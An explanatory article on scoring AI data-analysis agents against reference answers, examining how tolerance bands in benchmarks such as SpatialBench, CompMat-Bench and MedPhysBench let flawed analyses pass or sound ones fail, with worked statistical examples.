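# Scoring AI data-analysis agents against ground truth: tolerance bands and lenient grading

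## What does it mean to score a data-analysis agent against ground truth?

A data-analysis agent is a language model that opens data files, writes and runs code on them, and reports a result. Researchers test these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with stored answers. A grader, usually a short program, compares the agent's result with the stored answer and returns pass or fail. When the result is a number, the grader often accepts any value inside a tolerance band, a range around the stored answer. A band of plus or minus 15 percent around 200, for example, runs from 170 to 230. People then read a pass as evidence that the agent analysed the data correctly, although the grader checked only the number.

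### One task from start to finish

*SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collects 146 tasks from spatial transcriptomics, a family of laboratory methods that record which genes are active in a tissue and where. One of the simplest uses a kidney dataset of about 1.4 million cells. The instrument counts RNA molecules in each cell, and analysts drop cells with very low counts early on because they carry too little signal to be useful. The agent receives the data from just before this step. Its task is to filter out cells with very low counts and return the number that remain in a single field, `cells_after_filtering`. The published prompt does not specify a cutoff.

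An agent would typically load the file, add up the molecules in each cell, look at the distribution, pick a cutoff and count the remaining cells. It submits the count in JSON, a plain-text format of named fields. The grader searches the transcript backwards for the submission, reads the count and compares it with the reference answer. The reference answer here is 1,374,915 cells with a tolerance of 50, so any count from 1,374,865 to 1,374,965 passes. A missing field or a malformed answer fails automatically. The grader does not check the agent's code or reasoning.

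The same group's larger follow-up, *scBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2026), covers single-cell RNA sequencing, which measures gene activity cell by cell without the spatial map. It has 394 tasks with the same structure. Each task also comes with notes, hidden from the agent, that record how the task's author solved it and why the tolerance is as wide as it is. Both benchmarks use five types of grader.

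| Grader | What the agent returns | When it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric tolerance | One or more numbers | Every number lies inside its band |
| Multiple choice | A letter | The letter matches the key |
| Marker-gene precision and recall | A list of genes | The list recovers enough of the reference genes (half, by default) and does not contain too many others |
| Label-set Jaccard | A set of labels | Shared labels, divided by all labels in either set, reach a threshold (0.90 by default) |
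| Distribution comparison | A percentage for each category | Every category lies within a few percentage points of its reference |

Numeric tolerance grades 36 of the SpatialBench tasks and is the most common type in scBench.

### Where the reference answer comes from

Ground truth is what is true of the data, or of the process that produced them. SpatialBench's configuration files use the term loosely for the reference answer, the value someone stored in the file, which can differ from the ground truth. How they come to differ depends on where the reference answer came from.

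When the data are simulated, the task author knows the true values because they chose them. *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026), from OpenAI, contains 129 problems of this kind in genomics and neighbouring fields. But a correct analysis may not recover the exact value that was put into the simulator. If a program simulates 100 tosses of a fair coin and 58 come up heads, a sound analysis estimates the chance of heads at 0.58. That is 16 percent above the true value of 0.50, so a grader that accepts answers within 15 percent of 0.50 marks it wrong. *GeneBench-Pro* therefore stores the estimate that the correct method recovers from the files as the answer. *AutoSciBench* (2026), which uses language models to write benchmark questions, instead instructs the model to use "the known generative parameters" as the answer when it simulates data.

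Simulation also moves the risk of error into the author's own code. Li and Ho sent 84 candidate problems to eleven outside experts. One reviewer found that the reference code for a genetic-correlation task incorrectly implemented the standard method the task named, so a correct answer would have been compared with a wrong key. Another traced an implausibly low correlation between simulated parents and children to a faulty formula. Li and Ho repaired both tasks, but 47 of the 129 problems in the final suite had no outside review. It is also unknown whether skill on simulated data carries over to real data, a limitation that Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) notes in an earlier benchmark set in a simulated biology lab.

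Ground truth can be a published result. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan et al., 2025) divides 20 astrophysics papers into 111 tasks and uses the papers' own numbers as the correct answers. In one of the easiest tasks, the agent filters a table of stars from the Gaia satellite by four criteria and counts the remaining rows. The expected answer is 864,268.

A published result depends on every choice its authors made, including undocumented ones, and later work sometimes overturns it. Anthropic gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that helps some patients and not others. In 2011 a paper reported a genetic variant that predicted who would respond. A study published a year later tested the variant in people with pre-diabetes and found no such effect, and an analysis that pooled five cohorts found a real but smaller effect than the 2011 paper had reported. A benchmark that stored the 2011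 effect size could have failed an agent for producing the better estimate. Ye and colleagues limit this risk by using only peer-reviewed papers whose authors supplied source code. In most cases, an author of the original paper also wrote the task.

A benchmark's makers can also work out the answer themselves through expert re-analysis. For scBench, Workman and colleagues re-ran published pipelines from the raw counts, using the papers' original parameters. Where a paper left a parameter out, they used a standard default and widened the tolerance. *KramaBench* (Lai, Vitagliano and colleagues, 2025), a set of 104 tasks drawn from published studies in six fields, adds a check by other people. One contributor reproduces the finding, a second tries to solve the task independently, and a third compares the two solutions and settles any ambiguity in the question.

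This procedure catches slips and vague wording. It is less good at catching a convention that all three contributors share, because they will agree with each other when an equally competent analyst trained elsewhere may disagree. A default that fills a gap in a paper is a guess about what the original authors did, and a wider tolerance band helps only if the guess was close.

The correct answer can also be a known property of the sample, established independently of the analysis. Anthropic asked experts to write 99 questions whose answers rest on facts about how the sample arose or on a separate laboratory test. Examples include which gene the experimenters knocked out, and which virus had infected a patient when a PCR test had already identified it. The answer key doesn't depend on any analyst's judgement, so it can cover questions that no human expert can solve.

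The main weakness of ground truth is that the recorded labels can be wrong. *Whose sample is it anyway?* (Toker, Feng and colleagues, 2016) compared the recorded sex of human samples with the activity of sex-specific genes and found apparent mislabelling in 46 percent of the datasets it studied. A later, larger survey, *Large-scale labeling and assessment of sex bias in publicly available expression data*, estimated that 2 percent of human samples are labelled with the wrong sex and that 52 percent of studies contain at least one such sample. The answer key is therefore much more likely to be wrong for a question that depends on every label in a study than for a question about a single sample. The true rates of mislabelling are probably higher, because this kind of check can't detect a swap between two samples of the same sex.

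A label may also be correct but impossible to infer from the data. Anthropic required each question's author to submit a notebook showing that the signal exists in the files, but still had to remove four broken questions after the human panel failed to solve them.

### Why exact matching is often unfair to numbers

An exact match is reasonable for some answers. Lai and colleagues require one when the task is to count the entries that meet a stated condition, and the Gaia star count is a similar case. Most numbers in data analysis are produced in less straightforward ways.

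The simplest problem is rounding. One of the answers to a GeneBench-Pro problem about the risk that remains after a negative genetic screen is 0.0396. An agent that did the analysis correctly but reported 0.04 would be off by 1 percent and fail an exact match. A benchmark can address this by specifying how to round, and *AutoSciBench* requires one exact rounding rule for every numeric answer.

Randomness is harder to legislate away. Leiden clustering, a standard way to group cells with similar gene activity, can return different groups when the random seed changes. In scBench, Workman and colleagues therefore avoid testing for an exact number of clusters. One task has 16 as its reference answer and accepts 13 to 19. *MDGYM* (2026), a benchmark of molecular simulations, goes further and computes the band from the randomness. A simulation runs for a finite time, so its averages carry a standard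 error σ. With x for the agent's answer and r for the reference answer, the grader accepts x when

|x − r| ≤ max(0.05 × |r|, 2.77σ)

The second term comes from textbook statistics. If two independent runs each have standard error σ, their difference has standard error √2 × σ, so 95 percent of chance differences fall within 1.96 × √2 × σ, or about 2.77σ. An agent whose simulation differs from the reference only by chance will therefore nearly always pass, however noisy the quantity is.

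Results can also change with the software version. UMAP, a method that lays cells out as points on a flat map, produces different coordinates in different versions of the library, so Workman and colleagues ask about the biology the map shows instead of its coordinates. Competent analysts also make different choices. One may drop cells with fewer than 10 molecules, while another drops cells with 10 or fewer. SpatialBench sets the 50-cell band on the kidney task to allow for that sort of difference. Larger disagreements between sound analyses of one dataset need much wider bands. In scBench, tasks that state only a goal have wider bands on average than tasks that also name the method.

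### The tolerance formulas

SpatialBench and scBench define their numeric bands in nearly the same way. With x and r as before, and ε for the tolerance:

- **Absolute:** pass if |x − r| ≤ ε. The kidney task uses ε = 50 cells.
- **Relative:** pass if |x − r| / |r| ≤ ε. A 15 percent band has ε = 0.15.
- **Minimum:** pass if x is at least a lower bound.
- **Maximum:** pass if x is at most an upper bound.
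- **Asymmetric** (scBench only): pass if r − ε_lower ≤ x ≤ r + ε_upper. With r = 100, 5 below and 20 above, the band runs from 95 to 120.

Unlike an absolute band, a relative band widens as the reference answer grows. A 15 percent band allows an error of about 206,000 cells when the reference answer is 1,374,915 cells, but less than 2 clusters when it is 12 clusters. A relative band is undefined when the reference answer is zero, because the formula divides by that answer. For example, one SpatialBench task asks for the average of a set of standardised expression values, which is zero by construction, and its grader uses an absolute tolerance of 0.05. *TerraBench* (2026), a benchmark on Earth-system data, combines an absolute tolerance, a relative tolerance and a floor scale for each field into one effective tolerance.

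One-sided bands limit the answer in only one direction. In one scBench task, the agent must report how strongly a gene's activity falls in certain immune cells after treatment. The reference answer is −1.25 on a logarithmic scale, and any answer of −1.1 or lower passes, even −9. The grader therefore tests whether the agent found a fall of at least 1.1, which may be all the task's author wanted to know.

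Many tasks ask for several numbers, and in both benchmarks an answer passes only if every field does. ReplicationBench and GeneBench-Pro apply the same rule. An agent that gets each of five fields right 90 percent of the time, independently, would pass the task only 59 percent of the time. Real fields usually share earlier steps, so their errors tend to occur together and the penalty is smaller. Li and Ho defend this requirement by arguing that an analysis with the wrong final answer has not done the job, but they concede that the rule gives the same score to a run that fails at the last step and one that fails at the first. *TerraBench* averages the field scores instead.

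The all-must-pass rule is only as strict as the tolerance band on each field. Workman and colleagues say the rule stops agents from ignoring rare cell types in scBench, but in one of their blood-cell tasks an agent could report no dendritic cells and still pass that field, because the reference share is 0.7 percent and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. A 15 percent relative band would accept only shares of about 0.6 to 0.8 percent.

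Some benchmarks don't use a tolerance band. Lai and colleagues give approximate numbers a score of 1 / (1 + e), where e is the relative error, so an answer that is 15 percent off earns 0.87. The score falls so slowly that an answer of zero, which has a relative error of 1 for any nonzero reference, still earns half the credit.

### False passes and false fails

A pass-or-fail grader gives a false pass when it marks an answer correct although the analysis behind it is wrong or never took place, and a false fail when it marks an answer wrong although the analysis is sound.

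| | Answer inside the band | Answer outside the band |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound analysis** | Correct pass | False fail |
| **Wrong or missing analysis** | False pass | Correct fail |

The coin estimate of 0.58 was a false fail. A 15 percent band on the kidney task would allow a false pass. The band would run from about 1.17 million to 1.58 million cells, so an agent that skipped the filter and reported the raw total of about 1.4 million would pass. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) describes both faults as common in biology benchmarks, where defensible choices can fail and fundamental errors can still produce a passing number. An agent can also give the right number without doing any analysis. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, point out that scoring against a fixed key assumes that the agent derived its answer from the supplied data.

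Widening a tolerance band can only turn fails into passes, because every answer that passes a narrow band also passes a wider one around the same reference. Some of the new passes will be sound analyses that the narrow band wrongly rejected, but others will be bad analyses that should have failed.

Suppose a task has a reference answer of 200. Four sound analyses give 188, 197, 204 and 226, and four flawed ones give 150, 176, 214 and 310. A tolerance band of 5 percent wrongly fails two sound analyses (188 and 226) and passes no flawed ones. A 10 percent band wrongly fails one (226) and wrongly passes one (214). A 15 percent band passes all four sound analyses but also two flawed ones (176 and 214). No symmetric band around 200 sorts all eight correctly, because the flawed 176 and 214 are both closer to the reference than the sound 226. If those two flawed results had been 160 and 240, the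 15 percent band would have sorted all eight correctly. Li and Ho try to build that gap into each problem by checking that plausible wrong analyses miss the target by a clear margin.

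## How wide are the bands in use, and who chose them?

Tolerance bands in published agent evaluations range from a few thousandths of a percent to wide enough to accept an answer several times too large. A few widths come from analysing the same data in several ways, others come from the scientists who first published the result, and many are round numbers with no published derivation.

The comparison includes four more evaluations. *CompMat-Bench* (Zhang, Felix and colleagues, 2026) turns 15 recent simulation studies in materials science into 94 tasks. *ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) draws 102 tasks from 44 papers in four disciplines and requires agents to write a program for each task. Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026), a team of neuroscientists and computer scientists, tested agents on a seven-stage analysis of fly behaviour in *A case study of evaluating AI agents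 on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*. *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents* (Qiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains agents as well as testing them, and uses a band to decide which answers to reward.

| Benchmark | Quantity | Width | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialBench, Workman and colleagues | Kidney cells left after filtering (1,374,915) | ±50 cells, about 0.004% | Small differences in the cutoff or the order of filtering |
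| SpatialBench, Workman and colleagues | Cell-type shares in three datasets | ±5, ±10 and ±15, presumably percentage points | A general calibration procedure, with no reason for each width |
| ReplicationBench, Ye and colleagues | Published astrophysics results | Set for each value by the papers' authors | Sampling differences and numerical effects |
| CompMat-Bench, Zhang and colleagues | Computed properties of materials | ±10% by default | The reference is only one valid calculation; no reason for the figure of 10 |
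| DataMind, Qiao and colleagues | Numerical answers about data tables | ±3% | None in the prompts |
| ScienceAgentBench, Chen and colleagues | Times of falling asleep and waking, and sleep duration | Python's `math.isclose`, one part in a billion by default | None documented, according to Horstmann and colleagues |
| ScienceAgentBench, Chen and colleagues | Cells in microscope images | Mean absolute error of 30 cells | None documented, according to Horstmann and colleagues |
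| Fly-behaviour pipeline, Horstmann and colleagues | Output of each stage | Different for each task | Variation between valid solutions, and the harm an error does to later stages |

The kidney band is the narrowest of the bands applied to counts. A 15 percent band on the same task would be about 4,100 times as wide.

### Widths based on how far sound answers differ

Workman and colleagues describe how they calibrated the tolerance in SpatialBench. They analysed the data with several valid methods, measured the range of the results, and set the tolerance to accept all of those results and reject incorrect ones. They then tried near misses, such as off-by-one errors and the wrong gene.

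The band for the kidney count is meant to reject an analyst who removes 40 percent of the cells. That goal does little to justify such a narrow band, because 40 percent of 1.4 million cells is about 560,000, and a 15 percent band would reject that answer too. The choice between dropping cells with fewer than 10 molecules and dropping those with 10 or fewer sets a lower limit on the band's width, because the two counts differ by the number of cells with exactly 10 molecules. If the reference answer follows one rule, an answer that follows the other passes only when there are at most 50 such cells.

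Elsewhere in the paper, Workman and colleagues write that a reasonable minimum number of genes per cell is between 5 and 20 in some assays of this type. Two SpatialBench tasks ask agents to filter cells in imaging data by such a minimum and accept answers within 50 cells of the reference. If the prompt doesn't name the cutoff, an analyst who chooses 5 and one who chooses 20 can both pass only if their answers differ by at most 100 cells.

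Other filtering tasks in the benchmark have tolerances of 200, 600, 3,892 and 6,265. The last two look like the output of a formula, perhaps a fixed percentage of the reference count. The inventory lists the tolerances without the reference answers, so a reader can't tell which are stricter.

The calibration also missed some valid analyses. LatchBio, which built the benchmark, reports in *Human Verification of SpatialBench* that it had set some tolerances too narrow because the expert who framed the problem had not considered every valid method. One task uses a bone sample divided into small spots. The agent counts the spots in the top quarter for a collagen gene and calculates the correlation between two genes' activity within them. The reference answers were 762 spots and a correlation of 0.62. A human reviewer found 735 spots and a correlation of 0.85, but reached the same biological conclusion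 as the answer key. The correlation depends heavily on normalisation, the step that makes measurements from different spots comparable. A 15 percent band would have accepted the reviewer's count but rejected the correlation.

Independent experts eventually produced passing answers for 115 of the 159 tasks then in the benchmark. LatchBio found that vague instructions and mistakes by the experts also explained some of the other 44, so not all of those tasks have faulty bands.

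Ye and colleagues took the tolerances in ReplicationBench from the researchers who wrote the astrophysics papers. This helps because those researchers know which steps of their own analysis are noisy, but the width of each band then depends on one group's judgement. The sample tasks in the benchmark's paper also show the expected answers without the tolerances.

The error bars in a published paper would make a poor tolerance band. In one ReplicationBench task, the agent starts from the output of a statistical analysis of merging black holes and locates three peaks in the distribution of their masses. The expected answer puts the first peak at 9.9 times the mass of the Sun, with a 90 percent interval from 9.42 to 10.57. That interval reflects astronomers' uncertainty about the black holes. Two people who process the same output should agree much more closely, so a tolerance as wide as the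 interval could let calculation mistakes pass. A 15 percent band would be wider still, from about 8.4 to 11.4.

Horstmann and colleagues tie their bands to the performance of a scientist's own solution. For tasks with labelled ground truth, they score both solutions against the labels, and the agent passes if

score(agent) ≥ (1 − ε) × score(scientist)

With ε at 0.15, for example, an agent would need at least 0.765 where the scientist's solution scores 0.90. For tasks without labels, the scientist's output becomes the reference, and the agent passes if

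max |agentᵢ − scientistᵢ| ≤ ε

where i runs over all the outputs. Because this rule uses the largest difference, one bad output is enough to fail the task, however good the rest are.

Horstmann and colleagues chose the tolerance ε for each task with domain scientists, who considered how much valid solutions vary and how much an error would disturb later analyses. An error that is harmless in one study can ruin another. Locating 21 points on a fly's body, for instance, requires pixel-level precision because later stages use those positions to measure its gait. The team also suggests having two scientists solve the same task and using the disagreement between the two as the baseline, but did not do this.

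### Round numbers

CompMat-Bench breaks its 94 tasks into 1,191 checks, 696 of which are numerical ranges. Some of these ranges have only one limit. For example, a quantum simulation has a setting called the plane-wave cutoff that controls its resolution. The result changes less and less as the cutoff rises, so the grader accepts any value above a minimum.

By default, Zhang and colleagues accept the agent's calculated answers if they are within 10 percent of their own result. In one task, the reference answer is an energy difference of 6.1272 thousandths of an electronvolt in the magnetic waves of chromium nitride, so answers from about 5.51 to 6.74 pass. Their results sometimes differ from the published ones, mostly because the papers omit some inputs. That is a good reason to accept a range of values, but it doesn't explain why the same percentage should suit magnetic couplings, heat flow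 and the transmission of vibrations between crystals.

A researcher with a relevant PhD reviewed each CompMat-Bench task for leaked answers, unclear prompts, unreasonable references and scoring that could fail an essentially correct answer. The review questions did not cover whether a wrong calculation could fall within the tolerance band. The benchmark has some protection against this because the agent must pass every check in a task, and a typical task has 12.

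Qiao and colleagues apply their 3 percent rule twice, both times through a model judge, a language model used as the grader. First, a language model solves each invented question three times, and the judge keeps the question only if the three numerical answers are within 3 percent of each other. The judge also picks the best solution, whose answer becomes the reference. The prompt also allows "justifiable" differences, so the judge can accept larger ones.

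The second use is in reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from rewards for its own attempts. The judge gives a reward of 1 to an answer within 3 percent of the reference and 0 otherwise, although the prompt misstates the comparison formula.

The two allowances can add up. Suppose the three solutions to a question give 100, 101 and 103, and the judge picks 103 as the reference. An agent that answers 106 then earns the full reward, though it is 6 percent away from an answer that the judge treated as equivalent to the reference. A band that is too wide therefore not only distorts the score, as it would in an ordinary benchmark, but also reinforces the error in training.

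### Thirty cells in an image of nine

Horstmann and colleagues criticise one threshold in ScienceAgentBench in particular. The OSU NLP Group, which runs the benchmark, asks the agent to train a model to count cells in BBBC002, a public set of microscope images of fruit-fly cells, and to save a predicted count for each test image. Horstmann and colleagues report that the cutoff for passing was a mean absolute error of 30 cells, while some images contain as few as 9.

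Mean absolute error is the average size of the mistakes, whatever their direction. For n images, with xᵢ for the predicted count and rᵢ for the true count in image i, it is

(1/n) × Σ |xᵢ − rᵢ|

On an image with 9 cells, a program that found none would be off by only 9. A program that found 39 would be off by 30, more than three times the true count, and would still be at the cutoff. Because the test averages errors across images, a program can be off by more than 30 on some images and still meet the cutoff if its errors on others are small enough.

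A program that answers 40 every time, without counting anything, would pass on three hypothetical images with 9, 40 and 80 cells. Its errors would be 31, 0 and 40, giving a mean absolute error of about 24.

The Broad Institute, which hosts the images, uses a different measure. According to its *Benchmarking Methodology*, it divides the error on each image by the human count and averages the resulting percentages. The program that always answers 40 would have errors of 344, 0 and 50 percent, or 131 percent on average. Horstmann and colleagues also point out that the 30-cell criterion differs from the one in the paper that introduced the dataset.

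The way Chen and colleagues built the benchmark suggests how such a threshold could go unnoticed. Nine graduate students prepared the tasks and wrote each success criterion as a script. Nine subject experts then reviewed the tasks, but the list of materials they received includes the instruction, the dataset information, the reference program and a separate scoring rubric, not the script, so they may never have seen the threshold. The students also ran the reference programs for each other's tasks to check that the results could be reproduced. This check can expose a threshold that is too strict for the reference program, but it would miss one that is too loose, because a good program would still pass.

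The sleep task in the same benchmark is far stricter. If its script keeps Python's default tolerance, an answer of eight hours can be off by only about 0.03 milliseconds. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the cell-counting threshold may reflect a lack of deep domain expertise, and concede that this may be unavoidable in a benchmark covering so many fields.

### Fifteen percent in the laboratory

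The 15 percent band on the kidney count is an illustration. The closest figure in the table is SpatialBench's tolerance of 15 for cell-type shares in an ovary dataset, but that band is absolute. If the unit is percentage points, an agent could report a cell type's true share of 20 percent as anything from 5 to 35 percent and still pass.

Laboratories that measure drugs in blood work with a 15 percent limit. It appears in M10, a guideline on validating such methods that the International Council for Harmonisation, a body of drug regulators and companies, adopted in 2022. To validate a method based on chromatography, which separates a sample into its components, the laboratory prepares samples containing the drug at four or more known concentrations. It measures each concentration at least five times per run, in at least three runs over two or more days.

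The average result at each concentration must be within 15 percent of the known value, and the standard deviation can be at most 15 percent of the average. Both limits rise to 20 percent at the lowest concentration the method is claimed to measure.

The second limit rules out methods that are right only on average. Suppose a sample contains 200 units of a drug and five measurements give 100, 150, 200, 250 and 300. The average is exactly 200, but the standard deviation is about 79, or 40 percent of the average, so the method fails.

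A benchmark that accepts answers within 15 percent would share only the first of these limits. It would also usually lack the known standard, because its reference answer often comes from someone else's analysis. SpatialBench runs each agent three times on every task, but it grades each run separately and does not use how much the three answers vary.

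## Which errors can a tolerance band hide?

A tolerance band hides any mistake that moves the answer by less than the band allows. How far a mistake moves the answer depends on the data, the units and the other steps in the analysis, so the same mistake can pass in one task and fail in another. The first cases below assume that the reference answer is correct and the grader accepts any answer within 15 percent of it.

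### Common mistakes worth less than 15 percent

Suppose a task asks for the mean length of a hospital stay and the agent reports the median. Most stays are short and a few are very long, which pulls the mean above the median. Statisticians often describe such data with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the variable follows a bell curve with centre μ and standard deviation σ. The median is then e^μ and the mean is e^(μ + σ²/2), so

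median / mean = e^(−σ²/2)

With σ = 0.5 the ratio is 0.882. If the mean is 10 days, the agent reports 8.82 days, which is 11.8 percent too low, and passes. With σ = 1 it would report 6.1 days and fail. The agent misreads the question the same way in both cases, but its answer fails only once σ reaches about 0.57, so the verdict depends on how skewed the data are.

*Grading the Grader* (2026) describes an even more lenient grader, which collects candidate numbers from the agent's output, picks the one closest to the reference answer and checks whether it is within 2 percent. If the candidates included both the mean and the median, and the reference answer was one of them, the agent would pass even if it had meant the other as its answer, despite the narrow band.

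A tolerance band can also hide an error in the standard deviation. For a sample of n measurements, the sum of squared deviations should be divided by n − 1. Dividing by n is correct only when the data are the whole population. Using n for a sample multiplies the standard deviation by √((n − 1)/n), which for 10 measurements is 0.949, an error of 5.1 percent. A 15 percent band catches the mistake only when there are 2 or 3 measurements. An agent can make this mistake just by switching Python libraries, because the two most common ones have different defaults. NumPy divides by n, and pandas divides by n − 1.

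### When the reference is close to "no effect"

A relative risk compares how often something happens in two groups. A value of 1 means no difference, and 1.10 means the exposed group has a 10 percent higher risk. A 15 percent band around a reference answer of 1.10 runs from 0.935 to 1.265. An agent therefore passes if it reports 1.00, which means no effect, or if it reports 0.94 and concludes that the exposure is protective.

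Real effects are often small enough that a 15 percent tolerance band includes no effect at all. *Wood heater smoke and mortality in the Australian Capital Territory* uses a pooled relative risk of death of 1.08 for each additional 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.06 to 1.09. The confidence interval excludes 1, which would mean no effect, but a 15 percent band around 1.08 runs from 0.918 to 1.242 and includes it. The paper also uses estimates of 1.17 from studies in cleaner air and 1.209 from Queensland. Both would pass against a reference of 1.08, although they imply more than twice as much extra risk.

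The problem disappears if the agent has to report the extra risk instead, using the same data and analysis. The reference answer is then 8 percent, the band runs from 6.8 to 9.2 percent, and an answer of zero fails. The band for the relative risk was wide because the grader took 15 percent of the whole number, including the 1, which carries no information about the effect.

A tolerance band can hide an error that changes whether a result is statistically significant. If the reference p-value is 0.045, a 15 percent band accepts anything up to about 0.052. An agent that reports 0.051 passes, even though its result is non-significant at the usual cutoff of 0.05 and the reference result is significant.

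### Where the scale puts its zero

The width of a relative tolerance band depends on the value's distance from zero, so the same temperature gets a different band in Celsius than in kelvin. A 15 percent band around 27 °C runs from about 23 to 31 °C. The same temperature is about 300 kelvin, and a 15 percent band around that runs from 255 to 345 kelvin, or roughly −18 to 72 °C. The bands differ because zero is the freezing point of water on the Celsius scale and absolute zero on the kelvin scale.

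The problem is worse for calendar years, because a 15 percent band around 2020 accepts answers that are off by up to 303 years. The distortion is harder to notice on a logarithmic scale. A 15 percent band around pH 7 runs from 5.95 to 8.05, and an answer at either end gets the hydrogen ion concentration wrong by a factor of about 11.

### Errors that multiply

Many analyses pass the result of one stage to the next. If five stages each multiply the result and each is 15 percent too high, the final answer is

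1.15⁵ = 2.01

times the correct value. A grader that checks each stage separately, with correct inputs, would pass all five. If all five are 15 percent too low, the final answer is 0.44 times the correct value. To keep the final answer within 15 percent when every stage errs upwards, each stage must be within about 2.8 percent.

Some calculations enlarge errors in their inputs. The intensity of radiation from a small source falls with the square of the distance, so a distance 15 percent too short gives an intensity 38 percent too high.

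Errors in different directions partly offset each other. If three of the five stages are 15 percent too high and two are 15 percent too low, the final answer is 10 percent too high and passes a 15 percent band, even though every stage is wrong.

In the fly-behaviour pipeline that Horstmann and colleagues built, errors in earlier stages can spoil the last one. That stage tests, for ten genetic lines of flies, whether manipulating certain neurons with light changes how long a walking fly keeps each foot on the ground. Agents running Claude Opus 4.6 solved it when they received correct inputs, but none got it right in 12 attempts at the whole pipeline. Horstmann and colleagues then reran the agents' last-stage code from six of these attempts with correct results from all the earlier stages, and three of the six passed.

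This is evidence that errors carry over from one pipeline stage to the next, but it doesn't isolate how small errors multiply when each one passes its check. Some earlier stages had failed their own checks. The agents also wrote simpler code when they had to build the whole pipeline, and nearly half of the model files they submitted in the runs with full instructions did not follow the required interface.

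### Testing a grader with 97 known mistakes

In *MedPhysBench*, Nusrat (2026) directly measured which mistakes a grader catches. The benchmark covers calculations in medical physics, such as how long to run a radiotherapy beam or how thick to make a wall around it. Ten programs generate the problems, each at three levels of difficulty, and compute the reference answers from published protocols. The relative tolerance is 0.5, 1 or 2 percent, depending on the calculation, and is based mainly on how far rounding moves the answer.

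Before running any model, Nusrat listed mistakes that a physicist could plausibly make in each type of calculation, 97 in all. Each mistake is coded as a small program that returns the answer a person would get by making only that mistake. Many of the mistakes are possible at more than one level, which gives 180 combinations of mistake and level. For each combination, Nusrat generated 500 problems, computed the wrong answer to each, and counted how many of these wrong answers the grader rejected.

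How often the grader rejected wrong answers depended on how large the error was relative to the tolerance. In 146 combinations, the median error was at least twice the tolerance, and the grader rejected between 71 and 100 percent of the wrong answers. In 134 of those combinations, it rejected at least 95 percent. In 26 combinations, the median error was smaller than the tolerance, and the grader rejected at most 48 percent of the wrong answers.

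That last figure had to be below 50 percent, because a median inside the band means at least half of the wrong answers are inside it. The more useful finding is which mistakes were small enough to fall inside the band. The table gives some results from the hardest level.

| Mistake | Calculation | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out the effect of a metal wedge in the beam | Beam setting for a treatment | 100% |
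| Failing to convert a temperature to kelvin | Beam calibration | 95% |
| Leaving out the correction for charge lost in the detector | Beam calibration | 70% |
| Interpolating on a linear scale instead of a logarithmic one | Filter thickness that halves an X-ray beam | 43% |
| Reading minutes as decimal hours | Radioactive decay | 9% |
| Reading two scatter factors at each other's field size | Beam setting for a treatment | 1% |
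| Leaving out the polarity correction | Beam calibration | 0% |
| Leaving out the electrometer correction | Beam calibration | 0% |

In one of the 26 combinations, even a grader that required an exact match would miss some of the errors. To find how thick a concrete barrier must be, the analyst calculates one thickness for radiation that leaks from the machine and another for radiation scattered by the patient, and the thicker one largely determines the result. Leaving the field size out of the scatter calculation has no effect on the result when leakage requires the thicker barrier. The grader rejected 43 percent of the answers calculated with this error, and most of the rest matched the correct answer exactly.

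### Two corrections the grader never missed

The two mistakes at the bottom of the table belong to TG-51, a protocol for calibrating radiotherapy beams. A physicist puts a small gas-filled detector, called an ion chamber, in water and fires the beam at it. The radiation frees electric charge in the gas, a voltage pulls the charge to an electrode, and an instrument called an electrometer measures it. As *Comparison between TG‐51 and TG‐21* sets out, the protocol multiplies the raw reading by four corrections:

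M = P_ion × P_TP × P_elec × P_pol × M_raw

P_ion corrects for charge that never reaches the electrode, and P_TP corrects for the temperature and pressure of the air. P_elec corrects for the electrometer, which may read slightly high or low compared with a standard.

P_pol, the polarity correction, accounts for the slightly different readings the chamber gives when the voltage is reversed. *The contribution of the cable to the polarity effect* explains this difference by splitting each reading into two parts. One part comes mostly from charge freed inside the chamber and changes sign with the voltage. The other part, which includes stray charge from the stem and cable, keeps the same sign, so averaging the magnitudes of the two readings removes it.

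One of Nusrat's published problems gives a reading of 15.202 nanocoulombs at the usual voltage and 15.270 at the reverse voltage. Their average is 15.236, so P_pol is 15.236 / 15.202, or 1.0022. P_elec is 0.9984. The reference answer for the machine's output is 1.018, and with a tolerance of 0.5 percent the grader accepts roughly 1.013 to 1.023. Leaving out P_pol gives 1.016 and leaving out P_elec gives 1.020, so both pass. Leaving out both gives 1.017, which is closer to the correct answer than the result of either omission alone.

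An error of 0.2 percent would matter little to a patient. Tailor, Hanson and Ibbott (2003), in *TG‐51*, confirm that the polarity correction, P_pol, is normally close to 1 at the depths where physicists calibrate. But a model that never applies the correction will also omit it for a faulty or unusual chamber, where it may be large. On ordinary chambers, this model and one that always applies the correction both pass, so a pass doesn't show that the model will get the next calibration right.

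### Two mistakes that cancelled

Two mistakes that would each put an answer outside the tolerance band can also cancel enough to leave it inside. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) lists such cancellation among the ways a faulty mathematical solution can end in the right answer. Nusrat found it in the beam calibrations of GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model.

The first mistake was in calculating P_ion, for which TG-51 has one formula for pulsed beams and another for continuous beams. Every problem described a pulsed beam, but GPT-6 Luna used the continuous formula in all 20 of its answers at the hardest level, which made the dose too low. The second mistake was underestimating how deeply the beam penetrates. The model did this in 14 of the 20 answers, which made a correction factor, and therefore the dose, too high.

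Seven of the 20 answers passed, and four of those seven contained both mistakes. All 20 used the wrong formula for P_ion, so none of the seven passing answers followed the protocol.

Nusrat reconstructed the cancellation on ten published problems. In one of them, the wrong P_ion formula alone makes the answer 0.525 percent too low, just outside the band, and the penetration error alone makes it 0.75 to 0.98 percent too high. With both errors, the answer is 0.22 to 0.45 percent too high and passes. Answers with both errors passed on seven of the ten problems when the penetration error was at the low end of the range GPT-6 Luna had produced, and on two when it was at the high end.

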